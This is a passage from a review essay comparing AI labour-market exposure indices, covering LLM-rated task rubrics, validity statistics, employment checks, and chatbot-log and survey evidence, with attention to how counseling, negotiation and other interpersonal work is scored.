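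The reply fairly answers the complaint that the index gets autonomous performance wrong, but it doesn't justify the clause on human interaction. A negotiator may spend most of the working week on preparation, and a chatbot that sharply cut preparation time could halve the time the whole task takes without meeting the other side. If the index is meant to measure time saved, giving zero to every task that involves human contact needs its own justification, and the rubric contains none. According to a footnote, the 50% threshold corresponded closely in the authors' own trial labelling to whether AI could perform the core part of a task or nearly all of it. This suggests that raters were judging performance more than the definition implies.

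### Asking models how well AI would do

In *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024), Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues dropped the time criterion. They had three small open models (Mistral 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Orca Mini) rate how well a combination of language models, image systems and robots could perform each of 19,281 O*NET tasks, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Each task got the most common of the three ratings, or the lowest if all three differed. An occupation's score on their index, TEAI (Task Exposure to AI), is the average of its task ratings, weighted by each task's relevance, importance and frequency.

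A question about performance is closer to capability than a question about time, but it still calls for a guess. For the task "Conduct classes to teach procedures to staff", the models gave ratings of 2, 3 and 2. Mistral's explanation was that language models might write the materials but could not engage or assess the staff during a class. It added that robots playing recorded videos would lack the human interaction that training needs. The explanation did not mention a system that answers trainees' questions during the class.

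Colombo and colleagues then compared TEAI with four groups of O*NET skills. Social skills are associated with lower exposure (a coefficient of about −3 in all three versions of the regression) and cognitive skills with higher exposure (more than +5). In their simple scatterplots, however, occupations with more interpersonal work tend to score higher on TEAI.

The two results use different measures of interpersonal work, but they can both be right. Managers, for example, do a lot of interpersonal work and also need strong cognitive skills, which raises their exposure scores. The regression compares occupations within the same detailed group and holds the other skills constant, and in that comparison the more social occupations score lower. Citing only the negative link gives the impression that sociable jobs are less exposed to AI, when on this index they are mostly more exposed.

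Colombo and colleagues call social skills a known weakness of AI. Their regression can't confirm this because the scores it explains came from three language models, which probably picked up the common view of AI's weaknesses from their training text. To check the scores, the researchers had twelve participants from Prolific, an online research panel, review 400 tasks. The participants' answers supported the TEAI score about 75% of the time, but they saw each score next to the model's explanation for it, so the check mostly measured whether the explanations sounded plausible.

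A companion index, TRAI, rates how far AI could replace the person doing the task. Most teachers score high on exposure and low on replacement, and several health and care occupations score low on both. Rating exposure and replacement separately is an improvement on a single β. However, the replacement ratings come from another language model, which read a summary of the first three models' explanations, so any error in those explanations would carry over.

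### A British version with the interpersonal tasks spelled out

A different task list gives raters more definite activities to judge. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) builds its Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI) on the Skills and Employment Surveys, in which British workers say how important each of 44 activities is in their job. The list explicitly includes persuading or influencing people, selling, counseling or caring, and handling other people's feelings. Each worker's answers supply the weights, so two workers in the same occupation can get different scores.

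Henseke and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rate every activity five times for each of 25 groups of occupations. They changed the rubric by lowering the threshold to a 25% time saving, asking for the saving beyond what existing software offers, and having the model split each rating across the labels. For example, an activity rated 60% E0, 30% E1 and 10% E2 (invented numbers) would contribute 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Split ratings suit an activity such as "persuading or influencing", which may happen partly by email and partly in person.

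Gemini still put 30 of the 44 activities mainly in E0, including most interpersonal and emotional activities, along with manual ones. This is weak independent support at best for the low scores in *GPTs are GPTs*. The published prompt has no rule that assigns human interaction to E0, but Henseke and colleagues point out that the rating models' training data probably included the earlier exposure studies. Gemini's five ratings of the same item were nearly identical, with a single-rating reliability of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but a model that had learned a mistake in training would repeat it just as consistently.

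GAISI also offers the best evidence on how much the wording of the 2023 rubric matters. Henseke and colleagues re-rated the British activities with several prompts and two other models. Except under the original rubric, average exposure ranged from 0.35 to 0.43, and the rankings of jobs stayed close to the main version. The original rubric gave an average of 0.54 and a noticeably different ranking, and it was slightly worse at predicting which workers said they used AI. They suspect the all-or-nothing labels and the lack of occupational context. The threshold was not the cause, because raising it to 50% in one of the simplified prompts lowered the average only from 0.43 to 0.39.

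They also fitted the weight on E2 to predict which workers reported using AI. The best value averaged 0.24, about half the usual 0.5, although it predicted no better. With that weight, the housing mediator's β would fall from 0.40 to 0.30, and advising the tenant would count for about half as much. But reported use measures adoption, so a low weight could mean either that software for advising tenants wouldn't work or that nobody had yet sold it to housing offices.

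### Rating the same tasks for the AI of 2026

Mouchel and colleagues kept O*NET and the 50% threshold but updated nearly everything else. Seven open models rated 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. They had to assume an AI that could plan, browse the web, fill in forms and work in the user's email and office software. Each model had to split a task into two to five subtasks and label the whole task by the subtask that takes up most of the worker's time. Each model also received news and research passages about AI, and six O*NET ratings of working conditions, including how often people in the occupation have face-to-face discussions.

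The new rubric is more careful about negotiation because it allows different labels for preparation and for the talks themselves. It labels "outlining negotiation strategies" E1, while tasks that depend on in-person contact or are limited by "real time interpersonal dynamics such as speeches or instruction giving" remain E0. A task that includes both preparation and talks gets the label of whichever part takes longer.

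Although the assumed AI was far more capable than the one in 2023, many interpersonal tasks lost ground.

| Occupation | Task | 2023 label | 2026 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation and benefits managers | Negotiate bargaining agreements | E2 | E0 |
| Chiropractors | Advise patients about recommended courses of treatment | E2 | E0 |
| Phlebotomists | Explain fluid or tissue collection procedures to patients | E1 | E0 |
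| Lawyers | Present and summarize cases to judges and juries | E2 | E0 |

The exposure score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for paralegals, whose work is mostly documents, rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The pediatricians' score fell because the rubric, models and prompt changed, not because AI became worse at advising patients between 2023 and 2026. Mouchel and colleagues say that comparisons with the 2023 labels can't separate the effects of these three changes.

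They tested the added context only as a package. The seven models gave tasks an average score of 0.465 without the passages, the working conditions and the subtask procedure, and 0.311 with them, so the face-to-face rating's share of that fall is unknown. The prompt sensibly instructs the models not to let this rating override the task itself. The rating has the same weakness as in the IMF's complementarity index, because it records how often people now meet in person, not whether video or text would work as well.

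Most of the gap between the old labels and the new ones lies in E2 and E3. The 2023 labels put 41.4% of tasks there, and the new models put only 12 to 24%. How much such tasks should count is a judgement about software that doesn't exist yet, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle it. They varied the weight given to these tasks and recalculated the number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, using the 2023 labels, a plain average of the seven models, and an average weighted to match observed use of Anthropic's Claude.

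| Weight on E2 and E3 | 2023 labels (millions of workers) | Plain average | Version fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

At an E2 weight of 0, the new index classifies more workers as exposed than the old one does, and at a weight of 1 it classifies far fewer. Among interpersonal tasks, the 2023 rubric puts counsel in E2, so raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 doubles its contribution to a score. The 2026 labels put much advice to patients in E0, so it adds nothing to a score at any weight.

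Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in those zeros. The seven models are fairly small and were judging larger systems, which may have made them cautious, and no outside group of people has validated the labels. In the version fitted to Claude use, people had also used Claude for 12.5% of the pairs that moved from E2 to E0. One low-scoring task that users brought to Claude was recommending products to customers, which is part of the work of wholesale sales representatives. Use doesn't prove that AI halved anyone's time, so the label may still be right under the rubric.

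The retrieved passages are a less obvious source of caution in the ratings. Mouchel and colleagues explain some of the moves to E0 by noting that their evidence includes no deployed system that conducts live negotiations. That evidence came from 47 English-language news outlets and from research abstracts in economics, business, sociology and computer science. The abstracts also had to contain a term such as "employment" or "jobs" and one for AI or automation. These criteria would almost certainly have excluded a clinical trial of a therapy chatbot in a psychiatry journal. When one of the models rated a neuropsychologist's task of counseling individuals and families, it received passages about career counseling. It disregarded them and answered E0, reasoning that the work needs a person in the room.

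## Statistical tests of what the indices measure

Researchers have checked exposure indices without testing any AI system, by comparing their scores with other indices, the mental and physical demands of jobs, and later changes in employment. These comparisons need few resources and cover hundreds of occupations. But an index can do well on most of them just by separating desk work from manual work, so they are weak tests of whether it measures what AI can do in persuasion, negotiation and care.

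### Cognitive work under another name

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared the AIOE, the GPT-4 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and Michael Webb's patent-based score across 773 occupations. Webb's method, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe it, takes verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looks for the same pairs in O*NET's task statements.

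The first two scores correlate at 0.86 (0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). Both correlate closely with how mental or manual a job is.

| Correlation with | AIOE | GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability content | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Manual ability content | −0.91 | −0.83 |
| Routine task intensity | −0.33 | −0.30 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so how manual an occupation is accounts for about 83% of the variation in the AIOE. All other differences between occupations, including any difference between mediating a dispute and proofreading a contract, fall within the remaining 17%. Rai also found that a single factor explains about 88% of the variation in the AI applications behind the AIOE. If crowd workers rated "persuasion" as an extra application, their ratings would probably follow the same factor and barely change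 the ranking of occupations.

Rai calls this a problem of construct validity, meaning that the scores may not measure what they are named after. Language models do cognitive work, so a good exposure score should rise with cognitive content, but that doesn't explain the results for pay. Occupations with higher scores pay more, yet this relationship reversed for both scores when Rai held cognitive content constant. A study that uses either score to estimate AI's effect on wages may be measuring the pay of cognitive work in general.

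Webb's score, by contrast, correlates at only 0.03 with the AIOE, −0.03 with the GPT-4 ratings and 0.13 with cognitive content. Rai concludes that the other indices overlap with cognitive work because they rely on judgements by people or models, and adds that the validity of Webb's score is untested. Rai's exact figures need some caution because they come from a single-author working paper. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of 0.31 between Webb's score and Felten and colleagues' score, which is still low but ten times Rai's figure.

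The same overlap appears in a study of working conditions, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026). Yu found that across 754 occupations, those with higher exposure tend to have less hazardous, dirty or monotonous work. The association shrank after Yu adjusted for physical demands, required preparation and wages, and for the language model ratings it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Eight invented tasks

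An index can separate desk work from manual work almost perfectly and still be useless for comparing different kinds of desk work. In this invented example, the "true value" is an AI system's score, from 0 to 1, on a proper test of the task.

| Task | Index | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a patient | 0 | 0 |
| Repair a roof | 0 | 0 |
| Fit a pipe | 0 | 0 |
| Mop a ward | 0 | 0 |
| Write a payment reminder | 1 | 1 |
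| Write to a bereaved family | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persuade a debtor by phone | 0.5 | 1 |
| Counsel a distressed client | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation between index x and true value y is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Both averages are 0.375. The numerator is 1.125 and the denominator is 1.375, so r is 0.82, which most researchers would call strong validation.

For the last four tasks alone, both averages are 0.75. The four products in the numerator are +0.0625, −0.0625, −0.0625 and +0.0625, which add up to zero, so the correlation is also zero. Among the tasks that consist of writing or talking to people, a high index value does not indicate how well AI would do.

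The 0.82 comes entirely from the gap between the two groups. Adding eight more physical tasks with zeros in both columns would raise it to 0.87 but add no information about debtors or clients.

### Removing the physical tasks

Something close to this happened with a real index. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimated how feasible it is to train AI on each O*NET task by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and gets a reward for good results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 17,951 tasks. Any task that needs a body scored 0, and 43.9% of the rated tasks failed this physical gate. The model scored the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, such as whether the result can be verified and whether software can simulate the setting. With S as the average of the eight, the task's score is

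RL = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

The researchers then correlated their occupation scores with several versions of the *GPTs are GPTs* score, first using all tasks and then only the 10,011 matched tasks that passed the gate.

| Version of the exposure score | All tasks | Tasks that passed the gate |
|---|---|---|
| α (only E1 tasks count) | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| β, GPT-4 labels | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| ζ (E1 and E2 count in full) | 0.888 | 0.005 |
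| β, human labels | 0.854 | −0.102 |

The correlation of 0.91 with β mostly reflects agreement that AI cannot do physical tasks such as bricklaying. Among the remaining tasks, the correlations with β were 0.42 and 0.43 when two other models rated the tasks, so the drop doesn't depend on using Gemini as the rater.

Part of the drop occurs because removing all the low scorers narrows the range of scores, which lowers almost any correlation. But the correlation for α hardly fell, probably because many desk jobs, such as actuaries and graphic designers, already scored zero on it, so including the manual jobs had raised the correlation little. On ζ, 294 of the 847 remaining occupations have the maximum score of 1, which leaves little variation for a correlation to pick up.

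A low correlation doesn't show which index is wrong. The indices also measure different things, since one covers time saved by a 2023 model and the other covers training that could become feasible within five years. But the table shows that the 0.91 is not evidence that either index is right about conversations.

Mental health counselors, marriage and family therapists, and substance abuse counselors fall below the median on β but 5 to 7 points above it on the reinforcement learning index. Their higher position on the second index probably reflects little more than the fact that counseling isn't manual labor. The median occupation scores only 28.9 because so many manual tasks count as zero. Counselors score about 35, which is still below the average of 52 for tasks that pass the gate.

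The rubric for the new index also makes assumptions about people. It gives the lowest simulation scores to settings that need "real humans with genuine stakes", and it uses psychotherapy outcomes as its example of contested professional judgement. These are sensible guesses about what makes training hard, but no one tested them on a system trained to counsel or negotiate.

Averaging also causes a problem for work such as debt collection. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call a simulable setting a prerequisite for training, yet simulation counts for only one eighth of the score. Suppose a collection call gets 1 for simulation and 8 on the other seven criteria, because payments are easy to record and calls are easy to log. S is then 57/8, or about 7.1, and the task scores 68. That is well above average, even though by the rubric's own reasoning the task is impractical to train on.

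Mouchel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the 2023 labels with recorded use of Claude. They measured how often a task with recorded use was rated higher than a task without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 2023 labels scored 0.766 over 3,391 tasks, but only 0.543, close to chance, among the 1,863 tasks they rated at least 0.5. Even the 0.766 overstates how well the labels predict use, because the same labels help decide which Claude use counts. Mouchel and colleagues' own ratings scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on the smaller set, which is better but still far from reliable.

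Another check, which didn't use Anthropic's data, tested whether scores separate physical tasks from non-physical ones. The 2023 labels scored 0.815 and the new ratings 0.866 to 0.915. Making this distinction is the easy part of measuring exposure, and success at it doesn't show whether a model can calm a patient.

### Did the risky jobs shrink?

Employment looks like a tougher test because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. Broady and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities of computerisation with changes in US employment from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones.

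That is roughly the right direction, but the averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size, so a single occupation can shift them a lot. The high-risk group includes fashion models, whose employment rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average is about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk average.

The sample is also small and leaves out the middle of the range. Its 70 occupations all come from the lists of the 40 occupations most open to AI and the 40 least open, according to Microsoft's Copilot data. It includes several jobs that depend on persuading or advising people, but no counselors, nurses, personal care aides, mediators or bill collectors.

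| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Sales representatives of services (with some exceptions) | 0.85 | +14% |
| Personal financial advisors | 0.58 | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | −7% |
| Advertising sales agents | 0.54 | −25% |
| Public relations specialists | 0.18 | +15% |

Telemarketing fits the prediction best, though offshoring or call blocking could also have shrunk it without any AI that persuades people. The probabilities are little help for the other jobs, since financial advisors and advertising sales agents have nearly the same probability but their employment moved in opposite directions.

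In the same paper, however, employment grew by about 4% in the occupations most open to AI by the Copilot measure and fell by about 1% in the least open. Broady and colleagues don't claim that AI caused any of these changes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues read Frey and Osborne's predictions as covering a couple of decades, so five years is too short to tell whether those predictions were right.

### Why employment is a poor test of capability

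Even a perfect measure of what AI can do might not predict employment, because better technology can raise or lower the number of jobs. For example, a collection agency might have 100 people handling 10,000 cases a month. If AI halves the staff time per case, the agency needs only 50 people to handle the same number of cases. But if cheaper collection makes it worth pursuing 25,000 cases a month, including many small debts, it needs 125.

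Other events also affected employment in these years. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) shows that high-exposure occupations gained employment in 2020 and 2021, as professional work went remote during the pandemic. A comparison that starts in 2019 includes that gain and any later reversal.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of claiming benefits in each occupation group. Risk in the most exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November, and leveled off after the launch. The gap in risk between exposed and unexposed jobs narrowed in step with the rise in the US central bank's interest rate. When the researchers accounted for interest rates, exposure after ChatGPT's launch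 explained almost nothing more. When they left interest rates out, AI seemed to have a large and significant effect.

Frank and colleagues don't rule out that AI had an effect in some places. Computer and mathematical occupations did worse after the launch in a few states, including California, and the records leave out new graduates who can't claim benefits. But a researcher who saw only the rising unemployment could easily have taken it as proof that the exposure scores were accurate.

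The choice of rater can change the employment results too. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three frontier models apply the 2023 rubric to identical tasks. The highest average exposure from any model was 3.6 times the lowest. The estimated effect on county employment ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive and insignificant, depending on which model's ratings were used.

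Employment is an especially weak guide to what AI can do in care work. Clinics could hire more counselors because more people seek help, even if a chatbot that relieved distress just as well went unused because insurers wouldn't pay for it. Counseling would then look safe from AI, and a check against employment would wrongly count an index's high score for it as an error.

### Agreement as a defence

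Very different methods give similar results, which defenders of the indices can cite in their favor. The exposure score in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), built from 750 million Chinese job advertisements, correlates at 0.79 with the AIOE, despite the different country, language and data. Schaal scored O*NET tasks on such things as tacit knowledge and how much people's performance varies, instead of time saved, and the scores correlate at 0.72 with those in *GPTs are GPTs*. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) found that one common component accounts for 62% of the variation in 11 indices.

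This is good evidence that the indices share something real. The last of these papers labels the shared component general "cognitive AI relevance", which is close to Rai's complaint. The Chinese score also correlates at 0.54 with whether a job can be done from home, which that paper attributes to both being high for desk work. Yu points out that the AIOE and the language model ratings share O*NET as a source.

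*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) lowers the scores of occupations with interpersonal, regulatory or physical barriers to automation. The AIOE has no such penalty and tends to give high scores to jobs that involve a lot of talking. Yet the two indices rank 193 occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.84, which the paper presents as validation. Two indices can agree this closely while treating interpersonal work in opposite ways, so their agreement can't show which treatment is right.

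Agreement also depends on which indices are compared. Schaal found that older indices hardly relate to newer ones. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from Cohere's research lab, describes earlier work by Frank and others in which a decade of scores correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with one another. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of established scores did much better, explaining about 30% of the variation. This supports pooling indices, though only by the measure of how well they predict unemployment.

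A stronger defence is that the indices were built to rank whole occupations and do this fairly well. Mouchel and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.7 between occupation scores and observed Claude use, both for the 2023 labels and for all of their own versions. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* argues that, until better data exist, the scores give useful approximations of where AI is entering the labor market, as long as their limits are made clear. A state agency can reasonably use them to judge whether office clerks or roofers will encounter language models first.

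The ranking is least reliable for jobs that mix different kinds of tasks. When Mouchel and colleagues gave no credit to tasks that need extra software, the rank correlation between their fitted index and the 2023 index fell from 0.92 to 0.54. Lund and colleagues report that Yin's three models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that combine mental and physical work, where judgement and relationships matter a lot. Bill collectors and mediators both do desk work, so an agency deciding which of them to retrain would need to know how AI performs with real debtors and real disputes.

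## Chat logs and worker surveys

Records of how people already use AI are closer to real work with debtors and disputes than ratings of task statements are. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have analysed conversations with their own chatbots, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. These sources measure adoption rather than capability, though. Conversations also don't come with job titles, so researchers have to match each one to an occupation, and interpersonal work is often lost at that step.

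### Observed exposure and its filter

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, introduced observed exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. The measure gives extra weight to work they hand over completely. The data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses a program to match each anonymised conversation to the most similar O*NET task statement. The conversations date from August and November 2025 and come from the Claude app and the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own products.

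As Mouchel and colleagues write it out, the score of task i is

rᵢ = Uᵢ × Fᵢ × aᵢ

- Uᵢ is 1 if the logs contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, about 0.0025% of traffic, and otherwise 0.
- Fᵢ is 1 if the 2023 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* gave the task at least 0.5 (E1 or E2), and otherwise 0.
- aᵢ runs from 0.5, if people only used Claude as a helper, to 1, if they left the whole task to it.

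The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the share of working time wᵢ that Claude itself estimated for each task:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The filter Fᵢ sets E0 tasks to zero, which can remove most of an occupation's score. Suppose collectors spend 60% of their time persuading customers by phone and 10% writing reminder letters. Collection agencies have handed 50,000 of the calls to software built on Claude, and staff have used Claude as a helper on 100 letters. If raters labelled the calls E0 and the letters E1, the occupation would score 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. Without the filter it would score 0.6 + 0.05, or 0.65.

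Massenkoff and McCrory wanted to know which of the theoretically feasible tasks people already automate, so the filter follows from their definition. It may also remove conversations that the program matched to the wrong task. The filter discards little use overall, since Anthropic reports that only 3% of Claude use falls on tasks rated E0. But that 3% is an average over all work, and the clause about human contact didn't apply to most of it, so the figure doesn't show how much use the filter removes from counseling or negotiation. Massenkoff and McCrory say they could update the 2023 ratings.

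They also varied several judgement calls, such as what counts as significant use, and found that occupations kept almost the same ranking. This is reassuring about programmers and cooks, but less so about two jobs that consist of conversation, for the same reason that high correlations across all occupations were less reassuring about those jobs.

Most tasks score zero even without the E0 rule. Mouchel and colleagues found a positive score for only 7.6% of the tasks they could match. A zero can mean that AI can't do the task, that people use another product for it, or that fewer than 100 people tried it, which is too few to count.

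Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation, after computer programmers. Their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, where companies' own software sends the requests. This growth is the clearest sign in Anthropic's data that organisations are using AI to deal with people.

### Microsoft's applicability score

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024 to score occupations. They separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. If a tenant asks how to get a lower rent, the user's goal is to negotiate and the AI's action is to give advice. In 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no work activity in common.

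GPT-4o labeled the user's side and the AI's side of each conversation with whichever of O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities fitted. It assigned about three activities to the user and six to the AI. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, human annotators agreed with one another at 0.51 and with GPT-4o at 0.40. Agreement was not higher mainly because the boundaries between activities are unclear.

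The applicability score of an occupation is

A = Σ Kⱼ × cⱼ × sⱼ × wⱼ

Kⱼ is 1 if activity j makes up at least 0.05% of use, and 0 otherwise. The completion rate cⱼ is the share of conversations in which a language model judged that the AI finished what the user wanted. The scope sⱼ is the share in which Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and wⱼ is the activity's importance in the occupation. An activity with a completion rate of 0.8, a scope of 0.5 and a weight of 0.25 would add 0.1 to A. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate A for user goals and for AI actions, then average the two.

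This formula has no E0 filter, so a popular use of Copilot for advice counts regardless of how raters scored it in 2023. As a result, the results for interpersonal jobs vary more than in the task-rating indices.

| Occupation group | Applicability score |
|---|---|
| Sales representatives, services | 0.35 |
| Retail sales workers | 0.30 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Counselors, social workers and related | 0.25 |
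| Financial clerks, who include bill collectors | 0.24 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers, who include mediators | 0.17 |
| Home health aides and nursing assistants | 0.04 |

Counselors score almost the same as computer occupations, which the bottleneck indices would not suggest. This is likely because counseling shares activities such as explaining and advising with many other jobs, and Copilot did best at communicating, teaching and writing. The score for sales representatives probably has a similar explanation, since the activities that contribute most to the highest scores include answering customers' questions and explaining technical details, which are different from closing a sale.

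The success measures are also weak evidence for interpersonal work. A model can judge whether Copilot answered a question about grief, but the chat doesn't show whether the person felt better the next day. When researchers later tested the completion judgements on another set of chats, people's agreement with the model was only 0.12 and 0.29 on the same scale, and their agreement with one another was 0.25. The completion judgements did correlate with users' thumbs up and thumbs down, at above 0.75.

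Home health aides score near zero partly because Tomlinson and colleagues give less weight to physical tasks that a text-based system can't perform. This is reasonable for lifting and washing, but it means the score barely reflects an aide's conversation with a lonely client.

### What people use ChatGPT for at work

OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, classified individual messages, using the ten preceding messages as context. David Deming, a Harvard economist who also worked on the St. Louis Fed survey, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that professionals in different industries use ChatGPT for similar tasks. In nearly every occupation, the leading categories of work messages were documenting or recording information, and making decisions and solving problems. Even among educators, the top category was documenting information,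 not training and teaching others.

People in interpersonal jobs do use AI, but mostly for the work around their conversations. The message log would look the same whether ChatGPT taught well or poorly, because a teacher in a classroom has no reason to type a lesson into a chat window, and a pupil who asks ChatGPT to explain fractions at home isn't an educator using it at work.

OpenAI's later research tries to connect ChatGPT use to jobs in two ways. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, matched use to O*NET tasks without knowing any user's occupation. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, from July 2026, takes occupations from the roles users give when they join a ChatGPT Business account. It also separates generic messages from those specific to the user's occupation. The stated roles are better evidence of users' occupations, but they are available only for ChatGPT Business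 users who give one.

### Asking workers instead

Bick and colleagues avoided the matching problem by asking workers directly. They surveyed about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 online in each of four months: August and November 2025, and February and May 2026. Respondents typed in their job title and saw the ten most important O*NET work activities for that occupation. They ticked the ones they personally did, and those who used generative AI at work also ticked the ones they regularly used it for. The adoption rate of a task is the share of people doing it who use AI for it.

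By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Adoption was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct interaction with people or equipment. Only 5% of animal caretakers, 8% of receptionists and 10% of licensed practical nurses used it. None of the surveyed workers who collect specimens from patients or present menus to customers reported using it for those tasks. But each of these zeros may rest on as few as 20 answers, and if the true rate were 10%, a sample of 20 would contain no users about one time in eight.

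AI use is high in some jobs that involve a lot of persuading and advising, at about 80% among public relations specialists and personal financial advisors. Bick and colleagues also chart adoption for 15 broad activities that involve interacting with others. Resolving conflicts and negotiating comes first, selling or influencing others fourth, and assisting and caring for others last. Negotiation probably ranks first because managers use AI to prepare for difficult conversations. The survey counts any regular help with an activity, so the ranking doesn't show that AI systems do the negotiating.

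Bick and colleagues then tested whether exposure scores predict adoption. They report that the scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, though the oldest one they tried, a machine learning score from 2018, explains only 0.6%. The AIOE explains the most, at 53%, and β explains 40%. Webb's patent score explains 23%, despite its near-zero correlation with the other indices. Across tasks, the three *GPTs are GPTs* measures explain 7% to 44% of the variation.

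The misses are informative. Bick and colleagues used ζ, the version that counts E1 and E2 tasks in full, to predict each adoption rate.

| Occupation or task | Actual use of AI | Predicted use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | 54% |
| Customer service representatives | 30% | 61% |
| Special education teachers | 71% | 39% |
| Evaluate patients' or clients' conditions or treatments | 4% | 18% |
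| Help others get additional services or resources | 12% | 28% |
| Resolve personnel or operational problems | 40% | 17% |

An index that scored all human contact low would get several of these rows wrong. Special education teachers work with people all day and use AI far more than predicted, perhaps to plan lessons, while receptionists also work with people but hardly use it.

### Why the sources disagree

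The survey and the logs show very different uses of AI at work. Bick and colleagues calculated each activity's share of all AI use in the survey and in the three companies' data, and correlated the shares across 332 activities.

| | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.11 | | |
| Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.38 | |
| Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Every correlation is below 0.4, including those between the companies. Rank correlations between the survey and the logs are higher, at 0.35 to 0.57, because a few activities with very large shares cause much of the disagreement.

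One cause is simple arithmetic. The number of logged chats about a task is

C = ω × a × n

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers doing it who use AI, and n is the number of chats each use takes. Imagine that calming upset customers makes up 3% of work, that 10% of those who do it use AI and that each use takes two chats. Programming makes up 1% of work, 50% of programmers use AI, and each use takes 20 chats. Programming then produces almost 17 times as many chats, although its adoption rate is only five times as high. A log can't separate the three factors without outside data.

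The second cause is how messages are matched to tasks. O*NET task statements combine an activity with its purpose, and a program that has only the text of a message tends to match it by activity. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages fall under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET lists for occupations with only 2.4% of workers. When a counselor asks ChatGPT to tidy a letter to a client's landlord, the message probably counts as editing, not as counseling. In the survey, the same counselor could have ticked a counseling task.

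Matching can also confuse the two sides of a conversation. At least 7% of Copilot use was matched to "Respond to customer problems or inquiries", even when measured by what users wanted to do. Since this was a free consumer chatbot, many of those users were probably customers with problems rather than staff answering them.

A platform's users are not representative of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, calculated that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of enterprise ones, but 3.4% of US employment. Replacing consumer data with enterprise data reversed the sign of the estimated effect on employment, although the model family and method were the same. Yin and Ogut warn that an occupation can be nearly absent from the logs because its workers have little access to AI or because AI is displacing them, neither of which means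 that its exposure is low.

The survey asks workers what AI they use, so it records augmentation but can miss automation. If a collection agency replaced half its callers with an automated system, the remaining collectors could truthfully answer that they never use AI. The API part of Anthropic's data could include such a system if it ran on Claude and the task passed the filter.

### Emotional support outside a job

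Many people turn to chatbots for support. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports OpenAI's finding that 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% are games or role-play. The article treats these as niche uses compared with programming, at 4.2%, but 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is about 48 million. The number of people involved is unclear because one conversation can contain dozens of messages. The categories are also rough, since a widow's request for help with a eulogy may count as writing, and only some role-play is companionship.

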